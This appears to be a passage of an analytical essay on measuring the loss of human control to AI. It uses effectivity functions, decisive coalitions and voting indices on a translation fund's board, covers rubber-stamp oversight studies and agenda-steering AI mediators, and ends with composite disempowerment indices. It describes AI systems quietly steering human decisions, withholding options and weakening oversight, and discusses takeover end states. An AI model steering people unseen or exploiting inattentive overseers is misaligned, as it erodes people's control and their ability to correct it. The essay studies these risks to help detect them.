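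We could instead judge Ana's options by the preferences she had before the change. This prevents persuasion from hiding a loss, but it treats everything she has learned since as a distortion. She may have come to love teaching by doing it. Her earlier preferences may also not rank the agency, since she had never heard of such a business. Narrow circumstances can also shape earlier preferences. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for policy. She relies on a fixed list of central human capabilities, including many that people have long preferred to deny to women.

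Fixing the set of admissible orderings is a compromise. If we use both of Ana's orderings throughout, we still cannot rank her move from {L, C, T} to {T, E, G}, and the later failure of her agency still leaves her with less effective freedom than she started with. Persuading her to care about income instead of craft, or the reverse, cannot change either result.

But the set of preferences has to stay fixed. If an assistant convinced Ana that editing was the best work, and we added that preference to the set because she now held it, the failure of her agency would no longer count as a loss. A system that taught people to prefer whatever options they had left could make almost any loss disappear from the measure.

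The best of these approaches seems to be fixing the orderings before measuring and admitting a later preference only given evidence that it is more than an adaptation. One test is to offer the lost option again. If a publisher offers Ana a novel to translate and she drops the editing at once, her preference for editing was probably an adaptation. If she understands how she came to prefer editing and still turns the novel down, we have a reason to add the new ordering. The test has to happen while publishers still commission translations and Ana can still do the work.

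## Measuring the loss of human control in institutions

Ana can decide alone whether to accept a novel from a publisher, but she can't decide whether public money goes to literary translation. Suppose a public fund for translators has a five-member board that chooses each year, by majority vote, among grants for novels, a training college and start-up loans for agencies. No member can bring about any of these outcomes alone, but any three can together bring about whichever they like. To measure a loss of control in parliaments, ministries or company boards, we therefore have to describe the options of groups.

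### What a group can force

A group's options are harder to define than Ana's because the outcome also depends on people outside the group. Game theorists deal with this by asking what the group can guarantee. *Beyond Ability* (2026) gives the standard definition, in which a coalition *C* can force a set of outcomes *X* if its members have a joint plan that works regardless of the others:

*X* ∈ E(*C*) if and only if *C* has a joint action that keeps the outcome in *X*, whatever everyone else does

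E is called an effectivity function. It lists, for each coalition, every set of outcomes that the coalition can force.

On the fund's board, any three members can force {grants}, {college} or {loans}. Two members cannot rule anything out, so they can force only the full set {grants, college, loans}. If the rules let the treasurer veto the grants, she can force {college, loans} by herself, but she cannot choose between those two. The definition therefore covers the power to prevent an outcome as well as to bring one about.

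An effectivity function describes what each coalition can force, regardless of what anyone wants, so we can use set inclusion to compare a group before and after a reform. If some coalitions can no longer force outcomes they used to, and no coalition can force anything new, people have lost options whatever their preferences.

The condition "whatever everyone else does" is strict. Suppose a third of a firm's customers boycott it. The boycott may succeed if everyone else shops as usual, but the other customers could defeat it by buying more, so by this definition the boycotters cannot force the firm to do anything. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019), which traces effectivity functions back to Rosenthal in 1972 and to Moulin and Peleg in 1982, uses a looser version that holds other people's behaviour fixed, so the boycotters do have an option. The looser version is reasonable when outsiders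 are unlikely to react, but the strict version is safer if the outsiders include AI systems that would respond to resistance.

### Counting decisive coalitions

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), of the American policy research organisation RAND, apply similar ideas to AI in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They call what people stand to lose "collective human agency", which The Washington Stand's *When the Machine Decides* (2026) summarises as humanity's capacity to make important choices about shared resources, institutions and the social environment.

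Moon and Boudreaux's model is about decisive coalitions, groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. They propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how many members the minimal ones have, and who those members are. They also describe three ways people could lose control. Institutions can remove people from decisions, give AI systems a part in decisions, or let AI systems determine which alternatives people consider.

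We can apply the metrics to the fund's board. Five people deciding by majority have ten minimal decisive coalitions, one for each way of choosing three members from five. If two AI systems join, a majority is four of seven, and there are 35 minimal coalitions. Five of these contain only people, 20 contain three people and one AI system, and ten contain two of each.

| Change to the board | Size of a minimal coalition | Number of minimal coalitions | Number that are all human |
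|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Two people leave | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Two AI systems join | 4 | 35 | 5 |
| Two AI systems replace two people | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| An AI system selects the proposals | 3 | 10 | 10 |

No single metric detects every change. When AI systems replace two people, only the composition of the coalitions changes. When two people leave, the remaining coalitions are smaller but still entirely human. When two AI systems join, minimal coalitions get larger, so more members have to agree, but two people can now win a vote with the support of both AI systems, whereas before it took three people.

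Effectivity functions help us interpret these numbers. After the AI systems join, three people can no longer force an outcome on their own, and no group of people can force anything it could not force before, so the change is a loss by set inclusion. Any four people can still force any outcome, so the people have lost only the ability to settle a three-to-two disagreement on their own. If two people leave instead, any two of the three remaining members can decide, which they could not do before, but groups that relied on the departing members lose power, so inclusion cannot rank this change.

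An AI system can be part of a decisive coalition without a seat on the board. If a grant requires both a majority and a risk score above 60, the system that calculates the score belongs to every coalition that can award a grant. Who controls an AI system also matters. If a company can tell both AI members how to vote, it has gained two votes, and a table that divides members into people and machines would not show this.

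Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. If that coalition is one AI system, people have no formal control left. But a board of five people that requires unanimity also has a single minimal coalition, made up of all five, and each of them has a veto. We need the coalition's size and composition to distinguish these cases. The metrics can also conflict before the end state is reached. When two AI systems join the fund's board, the number of minimal coalitions rises from 10 to 35, which is further from one, but the share that are all human falls from 100% to 14%. We would need to weight the metrics to say whether the board is closer to the end state.

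### Voting power indices

An older approach scores each member by the share of all possible combinations of the other members' votes in which that member's vote changes the result. Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist, proposed it in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf arrived at much the same idea in 1965.

On a board of five, a member's vote decides the outcome when the other four split evenly. This happens in 6 of the 16 possible combinations of their votes, so her score is 0.375. On a board of seven, the other six split evenly in 20 of 64 combinations, so her score is about 0.31. By this measure, each person loses a sixth of her voting power when the two AI systems join.

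The loss is greater if the two AI systems run on the same model and always vote alike. They then act as one member with two votes, and their shared vote changes the result in 20 of 32 combinations, for a score of 0.625. Each person's score falls to 8/32, or 0.25. The list of 35 minimal coalitions does not reflect this greater loss, because it is the same whether or not the systems vote together.

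The index can also identify voters who have no power. Banzhaf's best-known example was the board of Nassau County in New York State, where six members once held 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes, and a measure needed 16 to pass. Any two of the three members with the most votes could pass a measure, but one of them could not pass it even with the support of all three other members, so those three members' votes never affected the result.

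But a complete ranking again requires an assumption, in this case that every combination of votes is equally likely. If four members of the fund's board always agree, the fifth never changes the outcome, but her score is still 0.375. The index also assumes that there is a proposal to vote on and that who wrote it does not matter.

### Who chooses the proposals

Suppose the fund's staff start using an AI system to select proposals for the board, and the system drops the grants for novels. The board still has ten minimal coalitions, all human, and each member's voting power is still 0.375. But those coalitions can now force only {college} or {loans}. The new set of outcomes is a proper subset of the old one, so the change is a loss under inclusion, even though the coalition count and the voting index stay the same.

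The system could have great influence even without excluding anything permanently. In the simplest model in *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025), an AI mediator makes a proposal, and members vote for it if it is closer to what they want than the status quo is. Suppose 10% of the fund's money goes to literary translation, and the five members want 20%, 30%, 50%, 60% and 70%. The member who wants 50% will accept any share above 10% and below 90%, and the two who want more will vote with her. The mediator can therefore win a majority for any share from 11% to 89%. If members could make their own proposals, we would expect them to settle near 50%, the middle member's preference.

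A mediator could use the same power to help the board. The paper is about finding compromises that groups will support, and an AI system might suggest a combination of grants and loans that no member had thought of. If it adds that option and drops another, neither the old set of options nor the new one contains the other, so we can no longer rank the two sets by inclusion.

In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this form of control "practically invisible" because people do not know about the options that AI systems have left out. An institution could make it visible by keeping every rejected proposal and sending its board a random sample each year. If board members often vote for proposals from the sample, the system has been withholding options they want.

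Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, examine decisions that come before any shortlist: whether to use AI for a purpose at all, which data to train it on, how to label the data and what the system should aim for. They note that a small number of people usually make these choices, and argue that the public should have a say in each. They also treat a finished AI system as a voting rule that turns people's preferences into an outcome, so we can ask how the outcome responds when the preferences change. For the fund, we could keep the applications the same, change what translators say they want, and see whether the shortlist changes. If it never does, their stated wishes have no influence on which options reach the board.

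### Formal and real authority

A board member who approves whatever an AI system recommends has full power under all these measures. An effectivity function records only whether a suitable plan exists, and "reject the bad recommendations" counts as one even if the board member cannot tell which recommendations are bad. *The autonomy paradox* (World Economic Forum, 2026), an article by a technology executive, gives the examples of a recruiter with an AI-generated shortlist and a credit officer with a risk score. Both make the final decision, but only after software has filtered and ordered what they see.

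Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI advice, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority is. Override rates are easy to record but hard to interpret. If a system is wrong 2% of the time, a reviewer who catches every error and one who rejects every fiftieth case without reading it will both override 2% of cases. Even good overrides may be too rare to prevent much harm. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulated shoppers whose AI agents a platform and its sellers could exploit. The harm fell by 9% when shoppers ignored the agent and chose the best product 10% of the time, and by 59% when they did so half the time.

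Planted errors are more informative. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask users for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. In a controlled study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one request replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The exact figures may not apply elsewhere, because the testers had no projects of their own at risk and Anthropic was making the case for replacing these approvals with an automated check. The decline is consistent with fatigue, although people who reached 50 requests may have been less careful from the start.

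Users were much more critical of the agent's plans, rejecting 39% of them. An institution that asks for more approvals may therefore get less oversight, since one decision about a plan can involve more judgement than fifty approvals of individual commands.

People can also fail to notice that a system has become unreliable. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, describes a randomised study of 48 physicians who classified heart sounds with help from an AI system. The researchers reduced the system's reliability in steps from 90% to zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%, and when asked directly, only 37.5% said that the system had got worse. In the last stage the AI was always wrong, so every correct answer was an override, and the physicians must have overridden it more than half the time. In an official report, that rate would look like firm control.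 The study used a laboratory task, and the system failed far more abruptly than most would in practice.

Steering is even harder to notice when no answer is wrong. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 experienced analysts to evaluate a fictional farm advice programme with an AI agent. On each of several decisions, a coin toss determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for that option. On four decisions about methods, the analysts followed the agent 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Most remembered their decisions accurately, and more than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. Only 15% mentioned the agent when explaining their choices. The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation, 17 percentage points, was not statistically significant.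 But the options it favoured on methods correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

The AI also improved the analyses. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. A ministry could reasonably accept some AI influence in exchange for fewer seriously flawed analyses. But the researchers also warned, according to the same report, that many teams using one model could reach a false consensus. If all five members of the fund's board consult the same assistant, they may vote like the two identical AI members described earlier, even though the table would still show ten all-human coalitions. We could measure this influence by randomising the advice, as the trial did, and seeing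 how much the decisions change.

People don't defer to AI in every setting. In an experiment reported in *Humans Monitoring AI* (Parker, 2026), education experts reviewed identical grading recommendations, and those who thought an algorithm had produced them intervened more against harsh ones than those who thought a person had. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research on Kentucky judges who adjusted to a risk assessment tool's recommendations, then drifted back toward their earlier practice. Expertise also sometimes helps. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes 20 professionals doing a data science task with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions, and experts more often gave up speed to check the work. However, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes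 research in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had the better AI, apparently because they stopped paying attention.

The evidence on remedies is also mixed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends making reviewers form a judgement before they see the AI's, and Boudreaux says he does this. In the heart sound study, physicians who judged first performed no better overall, and in the last stage they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Two of the other suggestions, requiring reasons for agreement and auditing a sample of approvals, would at least produce evidence about whether reviewers are checking the AI's answers.

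We can judge whether people have enough time to make decisions without knowing how well they decide. Suppose a caseworker needs 20 minutes to check a file and must approve 120 files in an eight-hour day. She can check at most 24, so she must approve at least 80% without a full check, however conscientious she is. The limit is more severe when AI systems act faster than people can respond. *AI as Strategist* (2026), based on experiments with AI models in strategic contests, predicts that such systems will exchange dozens of moves a day and warns that leaders could become "helpless observers".

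### Looking for a point of no return

Moon and Boudreaux hope to identify the point beyond which a loss of control could become irreversible. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to recover from the end state. The AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the necessary skills, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complex. Only the first reason is about coalitions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes the influence people have at a given time from the probability that they will keep or regain it. A list of decisive coalitions measures people's influence at a given time but provides little information about that probability.

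We can sometimes find an exact threshold for a formal rule. Suppose two AI systems have joined the fund's board, which now has seven members. If removing them takes four votes, any four of the five people can restore the all-human board. If it takes five, all five people must agree. If it takes six, the people cannot force the removal, even though any four of them can still win an ordinary vote. The option of restoring human control has then disappeared well before the end state. A parliament could still dissolve the fund, however, so the loss is irreversible only from inside the institution.

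There is no such sharp line for skills. Suppose a ministry needs 20 trained officers to run a service without AI, has 50, and trains no replacements. It will have too few in the ninth year if it loses 10% of them a year, or in the eighteenth if it loses 5%. Even then it could train more people, at greater cost and with a longer delay, as long as someone can still teach them. A date for the threshold would depend on assumptions about staffing, teachers and how long the public could manage without the service.

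*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) proposes a different threshold. An AI system crosses it when it has both the greatest capacity to change the state of the world and authority over a critical domain, even if people keep their official roles. The threshold could show where control lies, but a system that crosses it might still be easy to switch off.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that institutions lose their ability to deliberate as they delegate more, and that disempowerment will be irreversible by the time anyone can see it. If that were true, looking for a threshold would be pointless. But researchers can already observe people approving dangerous commands while institutions can still change their procedures. The Kentucky judges also returned towards their earlier practice, although they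 had kept both their authority and their experience of deciding cases. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising AI weakens the skills needed to supervise it, and warn of a feedback loop if developers train new systems on the approvals of inattentive users.

### Restoring human decisions as an option

The ability to restore human decisions can itself be an option if we describe it precisely. For the translation fund, it might be "people take over the selection of proposals within three months and do it to an acceptable standard". If two funds delegate the same work to AI and only one has this option, that fund's option set ranks at least as high by inclusion. The comparison may be harder once we include the cost, because a fund that has to cut its grants to keep trained staff gains one option and loses others.

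Evidence can help show whether the option is feasible. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require keeping the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge. The fund could test this by turning off its AI system for a month each year and recording how many applications the staff processed, how many serious mistakes they made and how long they took to reach a normal pace. If all three results get worse from one year to the next, the ability to restore human control has declined, regardless of how the results are weighted. If the staff become slower but make fewer mistakes, the two years' results are incomparable.

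A drill would also give the staff practice, so it could slow the decline it was measuring. The drill would have to cover the whole process, including the search for proposals, because staff who can only choose from the AI system's last shortlist have not recovered the options that the system left out.

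## Combining indicators of disempowerment across domains

Measures of work, information and institutions come in different units, so we can't simply add a hiring rate to an effective number of sources. Some measures may also improve while others get worse. A government that wants to know whether its citizens are losing influence overall must either find a common scale or report the results separately.

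### The proposed indicators

Kulveit and colleagues propose different indicators for the economy, culture and politics. For the economy, they would supplement labour's share of GDP with AI's share, counted separately from both labour and capital. They would also track the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, how much money those systems spend without supervision, and how wealth is divided between industries that rely on AI and those that rely on people.

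The proposed cultural indicators measure how much widely consumed content is created mainly by people, and how common and deep people's relationships with AI are compared with their relationships with each other. The political indicators include the complexity of legislation (a rough guide to whether people can understand the law) and the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces. Other proposed measures would show whether elections still affect what governments do and whether economic power gained through AI turns into political influence.

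The public website *Tracking AI Influence* collects metrics of this kind for the economy, culture and other social systems, alongside recent news. It is meant to record how much influence AI has over important functions of society. This doesn't measure how much influence people have lost, because AI and people can both gain influence at the same time.

Some of the data for such indicators would come from AI companies. *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*, written by a coauthor of the original paper, recommends treating companies' reports on how people use their products with some suspicion, partly because companies have an incentive to adjust the categories. In an OpenAI report on ChatGPT, for example, the category "self-expression" combined relationships and personal reflection with games and role-play. Anyone tracking how many people confide in AI would need to separate the first two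 uses from the last two.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* represents humanity's effective agency as a number from 0 to 1, where 0 means no meaningful agency and 1 means strong influence. It describes the interval as "an orientation, not a calibrated scale", and leaves open how influence is distributed among people and which decisions they can still challenge.

We can't meaningfully average scores on an uncalibrated scale, where only the order of the scores means anything. Suppose two regions of one country score 0.9 and 0.1, and both regions of another score 0.6. The second country has the higher average, 0.6 against 0.5. But squaring every score keeps the same order and gives the first country the higher average, 0.41 against 0.36. The paper avoids this problem by keeping survival, civilisational capacity and agency as separate components, which need not share a scale.

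### When using AI gives people more influence

*Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup* reports that Albania has appointed an AI system called Diella as a government minister. Diella began as a chatbot that helped citizens use online services, and the hope is that it will gradually take more responsibility for public procurement and so reduce corruption. Any indicator of AI's role in government would rise. But if officials used to award contracts for bribes, honest procurement by a machine might give voters more influence over public spending.

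The main objection to measuring disempowerment by AI adoption is that adoption can rise without people losing options. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* makes this objection in general terms, and it applies to most of the indicators above. AI's share of GDP could rise because AI produces things that nobody made before, while everyone else's income stays the same. The share of content made mainly by people could fall because people who could never afford to make films are now making them with AI. Laws could become more complex while citizens with good assistants understand them better than before, although those citizens would then depend on the assistants.

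Measuring everything people are able to do with AI would not answer the objection. Suppose an AI system gives someone a remote control for the universe without telling her what the buttons do. As the post points out, she is not particularly empowered. She would still score very high on both POWER and Klyubin's empowerment, because neither depends on whether she can tell which button produces which result.

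The post suggests testing whether people can predict important features of a system's behaviour. An artist is empowered if she can realise a particular vision, whereas making pictures by prompting current AI systems is more like curating. A reply adds the example of a piano, which lets a composer do far more than she could with her voice alone. A programming language that controls sound waves directly can produce any sound, but it does not empower her in the same way. Set inclusion would rank the programming language at least as high as the piano, but the prediction test explains why most composers would rather have the piano.

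We could also ask people whether they feel disempowered. Self-reports are cheap to collect and can reveal problems that no indicator was designed to detect, but they are least reliable when people have adapted to their losses or do not notice them.

The post's last suggestion is to check whether the people who oversee AI are only rubber-stamping its decisions, by sending them examples they should flag. The experiment with dangerous commands in Claude Code was a test of this type. Another reply warns that such tests mostly catch failures that testers already expect and can easily construct. They can miss failures caused by an institution's incentives. A reviewer may recognise an error but say nothing for fear of liability, or may report it to managers who take months to respond. A better test would follow each planted error until somebody corrected it and record how long that took.

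Results like these make adoption figures easier to interpret. Suppose a ministry doubles its use of AI. The increase is weak evidence of disempowerment if staff can still predict what the system will do and get planted errors corrected, but much stronger evidence if both abilities decline.

### Why a single index needs weights

An index that combines several indicators is called a composite index. *Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes one for culture alone, the Cultural Human Influence Index. It has four parts: the share of widely consumed works that people mainly created (*P*), the share of decisions about distribution that people make (*S*), how much people interact with each other rather than with AI (*R*), and how diverse AI-made and AI-selected culture is compared with a baseline of human culture (*D*). The index is

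*w*₁*P* + *w*₂*S* + *w*₃*R* + *w*₄*D*

where the weights sum to 1. Each jurisdiction sets its own weights according to its priorities.

Suppose two countries have the same culture, with *P* at 0.4, *S* at 0.2, *R* at 0.8 and *D* at 0.6. One cares most about interaction between people, so it gives *R* a weight of 0.7 and the other parts 0.1 each. Its index is 0.68. The other cares most about who selects what people see, so it gives *S* the 0.7 weight instead, and its index is 0.32. Local weights reflect differences in what communities value, but they prevent us from comparing countries by their scores. A government could also improve its score by changing the weights.

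The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) states that, besides choosing weights, any composite index requires decisions about which indicators to include, how to score them, how to put them on a common scale and how to combine them. The index underwent an independent statistical audit and a robustness assessment. But it measures whether countries have laws, programmes and other means of governing AI, not whether these work. A country could therefore have a high and statistically robust score even if its officials approve whatever an AI system recommends.

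*The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes a composite measure of how power is shifting among the groups that build, use or are affected by AI. The measure is useful for studying relative disempowerment. For example, if developers' power doubles while everyone else's grows by 10%, the disparity increases even though nobody can do less than before.

Combining domains requires judgements that are harder to defend than those within a single domain. Suppose that since some agreed date, a measure of people's options in work has fallen by 20%, a measure of their options in information has risen by 10%, and a measure of human control over institutions has fallen by 15%. If the weights are *a*, *b* and *c*, and sum to 1, the overall change in percentage points is

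−20*a* + 10*b* − 15*c*

| Work | Information | Institutions | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −8.3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −17.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | +4.5 |

If no domain has more than half the weight, the total falls by 2.5 to 17.5 points. It can rise only if information is weighted above 0.6, and it always rises if that weight is above two thirds. Someone might therefore conclude that people have lost influence overall unless information matters more than all the other domains combined.

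That conclusion depends on the scales as well as the weights. In the *Washington Post* experiment, AI answers raised the average reader's effective number of topics by 21%, but raised the entropy from which that number is calculated by only 13%. If a different scale turned the 10% rise in our example into 20%, weighting information and institutions equally would produce an overall gain of 2.5 points. Similarly, if the share of content that people make falls from 90% to 80%, we can report that the human share fell by 11% or that the AI share doubled. A rule that no domain may have more than half the weight therefore has no fixed meaning until we have chosen the scales.

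A weighted sum also assumes that a loss in one domain matters equally whatever happens in the others. Consider people who can support themselves by working or, if that fails, by voting for a government that will support them. Losing either option might do them little harm, but losing both would be a disaster. For Ana, contract work and teaching were fallbacks for each other in the same way. A weighted sum can't represent these interactions between domains, so Kulveit and colleagues' proposal to track them is important.

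Even with perfect scales, there might be no correct weights. Equal weights imply that a 20% gain in information exactly makes up for a 20% loss in work. If a society with more varied information and a society with more secure work are on a par or strictly incomparable, no such exchange rate is correct.

### Robustness tests for the Human Development Index

The United Nations' Human Development Index also combines unlike things. It gives equal weight to health, education and income. Economists have long asked how much its ranking of countries depends on these weights.

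The strictest test is to try every possible set of weights. This amounts to the dominance rule, because one country scores at least as high as another under every set only if it does at least as well on all three dimensions.

Foster, McGillivray and Seth proposed a less strict test in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* (2012). They start with the official weights and mix in a share *r* of any other weights. Let *A* be one country's lead under the official weights, and let *B* be the largest lead the other country could have under any weights. In the worst case, the first country's lead is (1 − *r*)*A* − *rB*, so it keeps its place as long as

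*r* ≤ *A* / (*A* + *B*)

A comparison is more robust when this fraction is larger. Foster and colleagues found that some of the index's rankings held under any change in the weights, while others were fragile.

In the three-domain example, equal weights give an overall fall of 8.3 points, while putting all the weight on information gives the largest possible rise, 10 points. The fall fails the strictest test because some weights turn it into a rise. The fraction is 8.3 / (8.3 + 10), or about 0.45, so we could replace up to about 45% of the equal weighting with any other weighting before the fall could become a rise.

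A different kind of test changes the formula and keeps the weights. Until 2010 the Human Development Index was an ordinary average of the three dimensions. Since then it has used a geometric mean, the cube root of their product, which gives less credit for a very high score in one dimension when another is very low. Suppose one country scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and another scores 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6:

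| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | **0.70** | 0.67 |
| Geometric mean | 0.62 | **0.66** |

The ranking reverses even though both rows use equal weights. This pair would also have counted as fragile under Foster and colleagues' test, because the first country leads by 0.033 with the ordinary average but trails by 0.3 on the third dimension, which makes the fraction only 0.1. In the three-domain example, changing the formula makes little difference, since the fall is 9.2% with the geometric mean instead of 8.3%.

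An index of disempowerment would probably be less robust to the choice of weights than the Human Development Index. Countries with higher incomes also tend to have longer lives and more schooling, so one country often leads another on all three dimensions, and the weights then don't affect which ranks higher. In relative disempowerment, people would become richer while losing influence. The more closely events followed this pattern, the more the overall result would depend on the weights.

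### Four ways to report the results

A statistical office could report results for several domains in at least four ways. It could publish a single index or the range of index values that different weights give. It could also raise an alarm only when every domain has declined, or whenever any domain falls below its own minimum. The table applies these four methods to the example, with each domain starting at 100 and a minimum of 70.

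| Method | Result in the example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Single index | Down 8.3% | The gain in information, and any disagreement about the weights |
| Range over weights, none above one half | Down 2.5% to 17.5% | The effect of the chosen scales, and losses that depend on how domains interact |
| Alarm when every domain falls | No alarm | A severe loss in one domain if another improves slightly |
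| Minimum for each domain | No alarm | Any loss that stays above the minimum |

A single index is easy to understand and to follow from year to year, and it produces an overall result even when a government has to act on incomplete evidence. But it allows gains in one domain to cancel losses in another. If the information indicator rose by 40% instead of 10%, the index would rise by 1.7% even though the indicators for work and institutions fell as much as before. The people who lost work might not be the people who benefited from better information.

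Reporting a range shows how much the result depends on the weights. If the whole range is below zero, people who disagree about the weights can still agree that there has been a loss. If the range includes zero, the office should report that the change is unranked. The office should choose the permitted weights before it sees the data, because it might otherwise be tempted to narrow the range to exclude zero.

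The rule that every domain must fall needs no weights, but it can miss severe losses. Human control over institutions could disappear without triggering it if people's news became slightly more varied. The rule also becomes less sensitive as we add domains. If indicators rose or fell at random each year, three would all fall together about one year in eight, but ten would do so about once in a thousand years. The rule could also miss a decline made up of unranked steps, like the one in Ana's occupations, if the office compared each year only with the previous one.

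Minimums are better suited to warnings because a gain in one domain cannot hide a collapse in another. If work and institutions declined again at the same rates, they would reach 64 and 72, and work would set off the alarm whatever had happened to information. Minimums also do not depend on the previous year, so they would still detect a long series of small changes. But like Raz's adequate range, they do not register losses above the threshold, so a country that began at 200 could lose more than half its score without setting off an alarm.

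Deciding where to set the minimums is harder. *I started with a workplace question*, a forum essay on how people come to depend on AI, calls for research on which thresholds apply when AI shapes consequential decisions. Kulveit and colleagues also ask where the critical thresholds lie. If a ministry needs 20 trained officers to run a service without AI, a minimum of 20 is easy to justify. It is much less clear how many occupations need to be open to a translator, or how many independent newspapers a country needs.

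The best method depends on how the result will be used. A warning should come early, even if it is sometimes wrong, so it is better to set a minimum for each domain and add a second alarm for rapid declines above it. A claim that people have lost influence overall needs stronger evidence. The office could make that claim most confidently when every domain has fallen since a fixed date, and more cautiously when the total falls under every permitted set of weights and every reasonable choice of scale. In the example, it could report large losses in work and institutions and a gain in information. It could add that the total falls if no domain has more than half the weight, but it would have to say that this result holds only for the scales it used.
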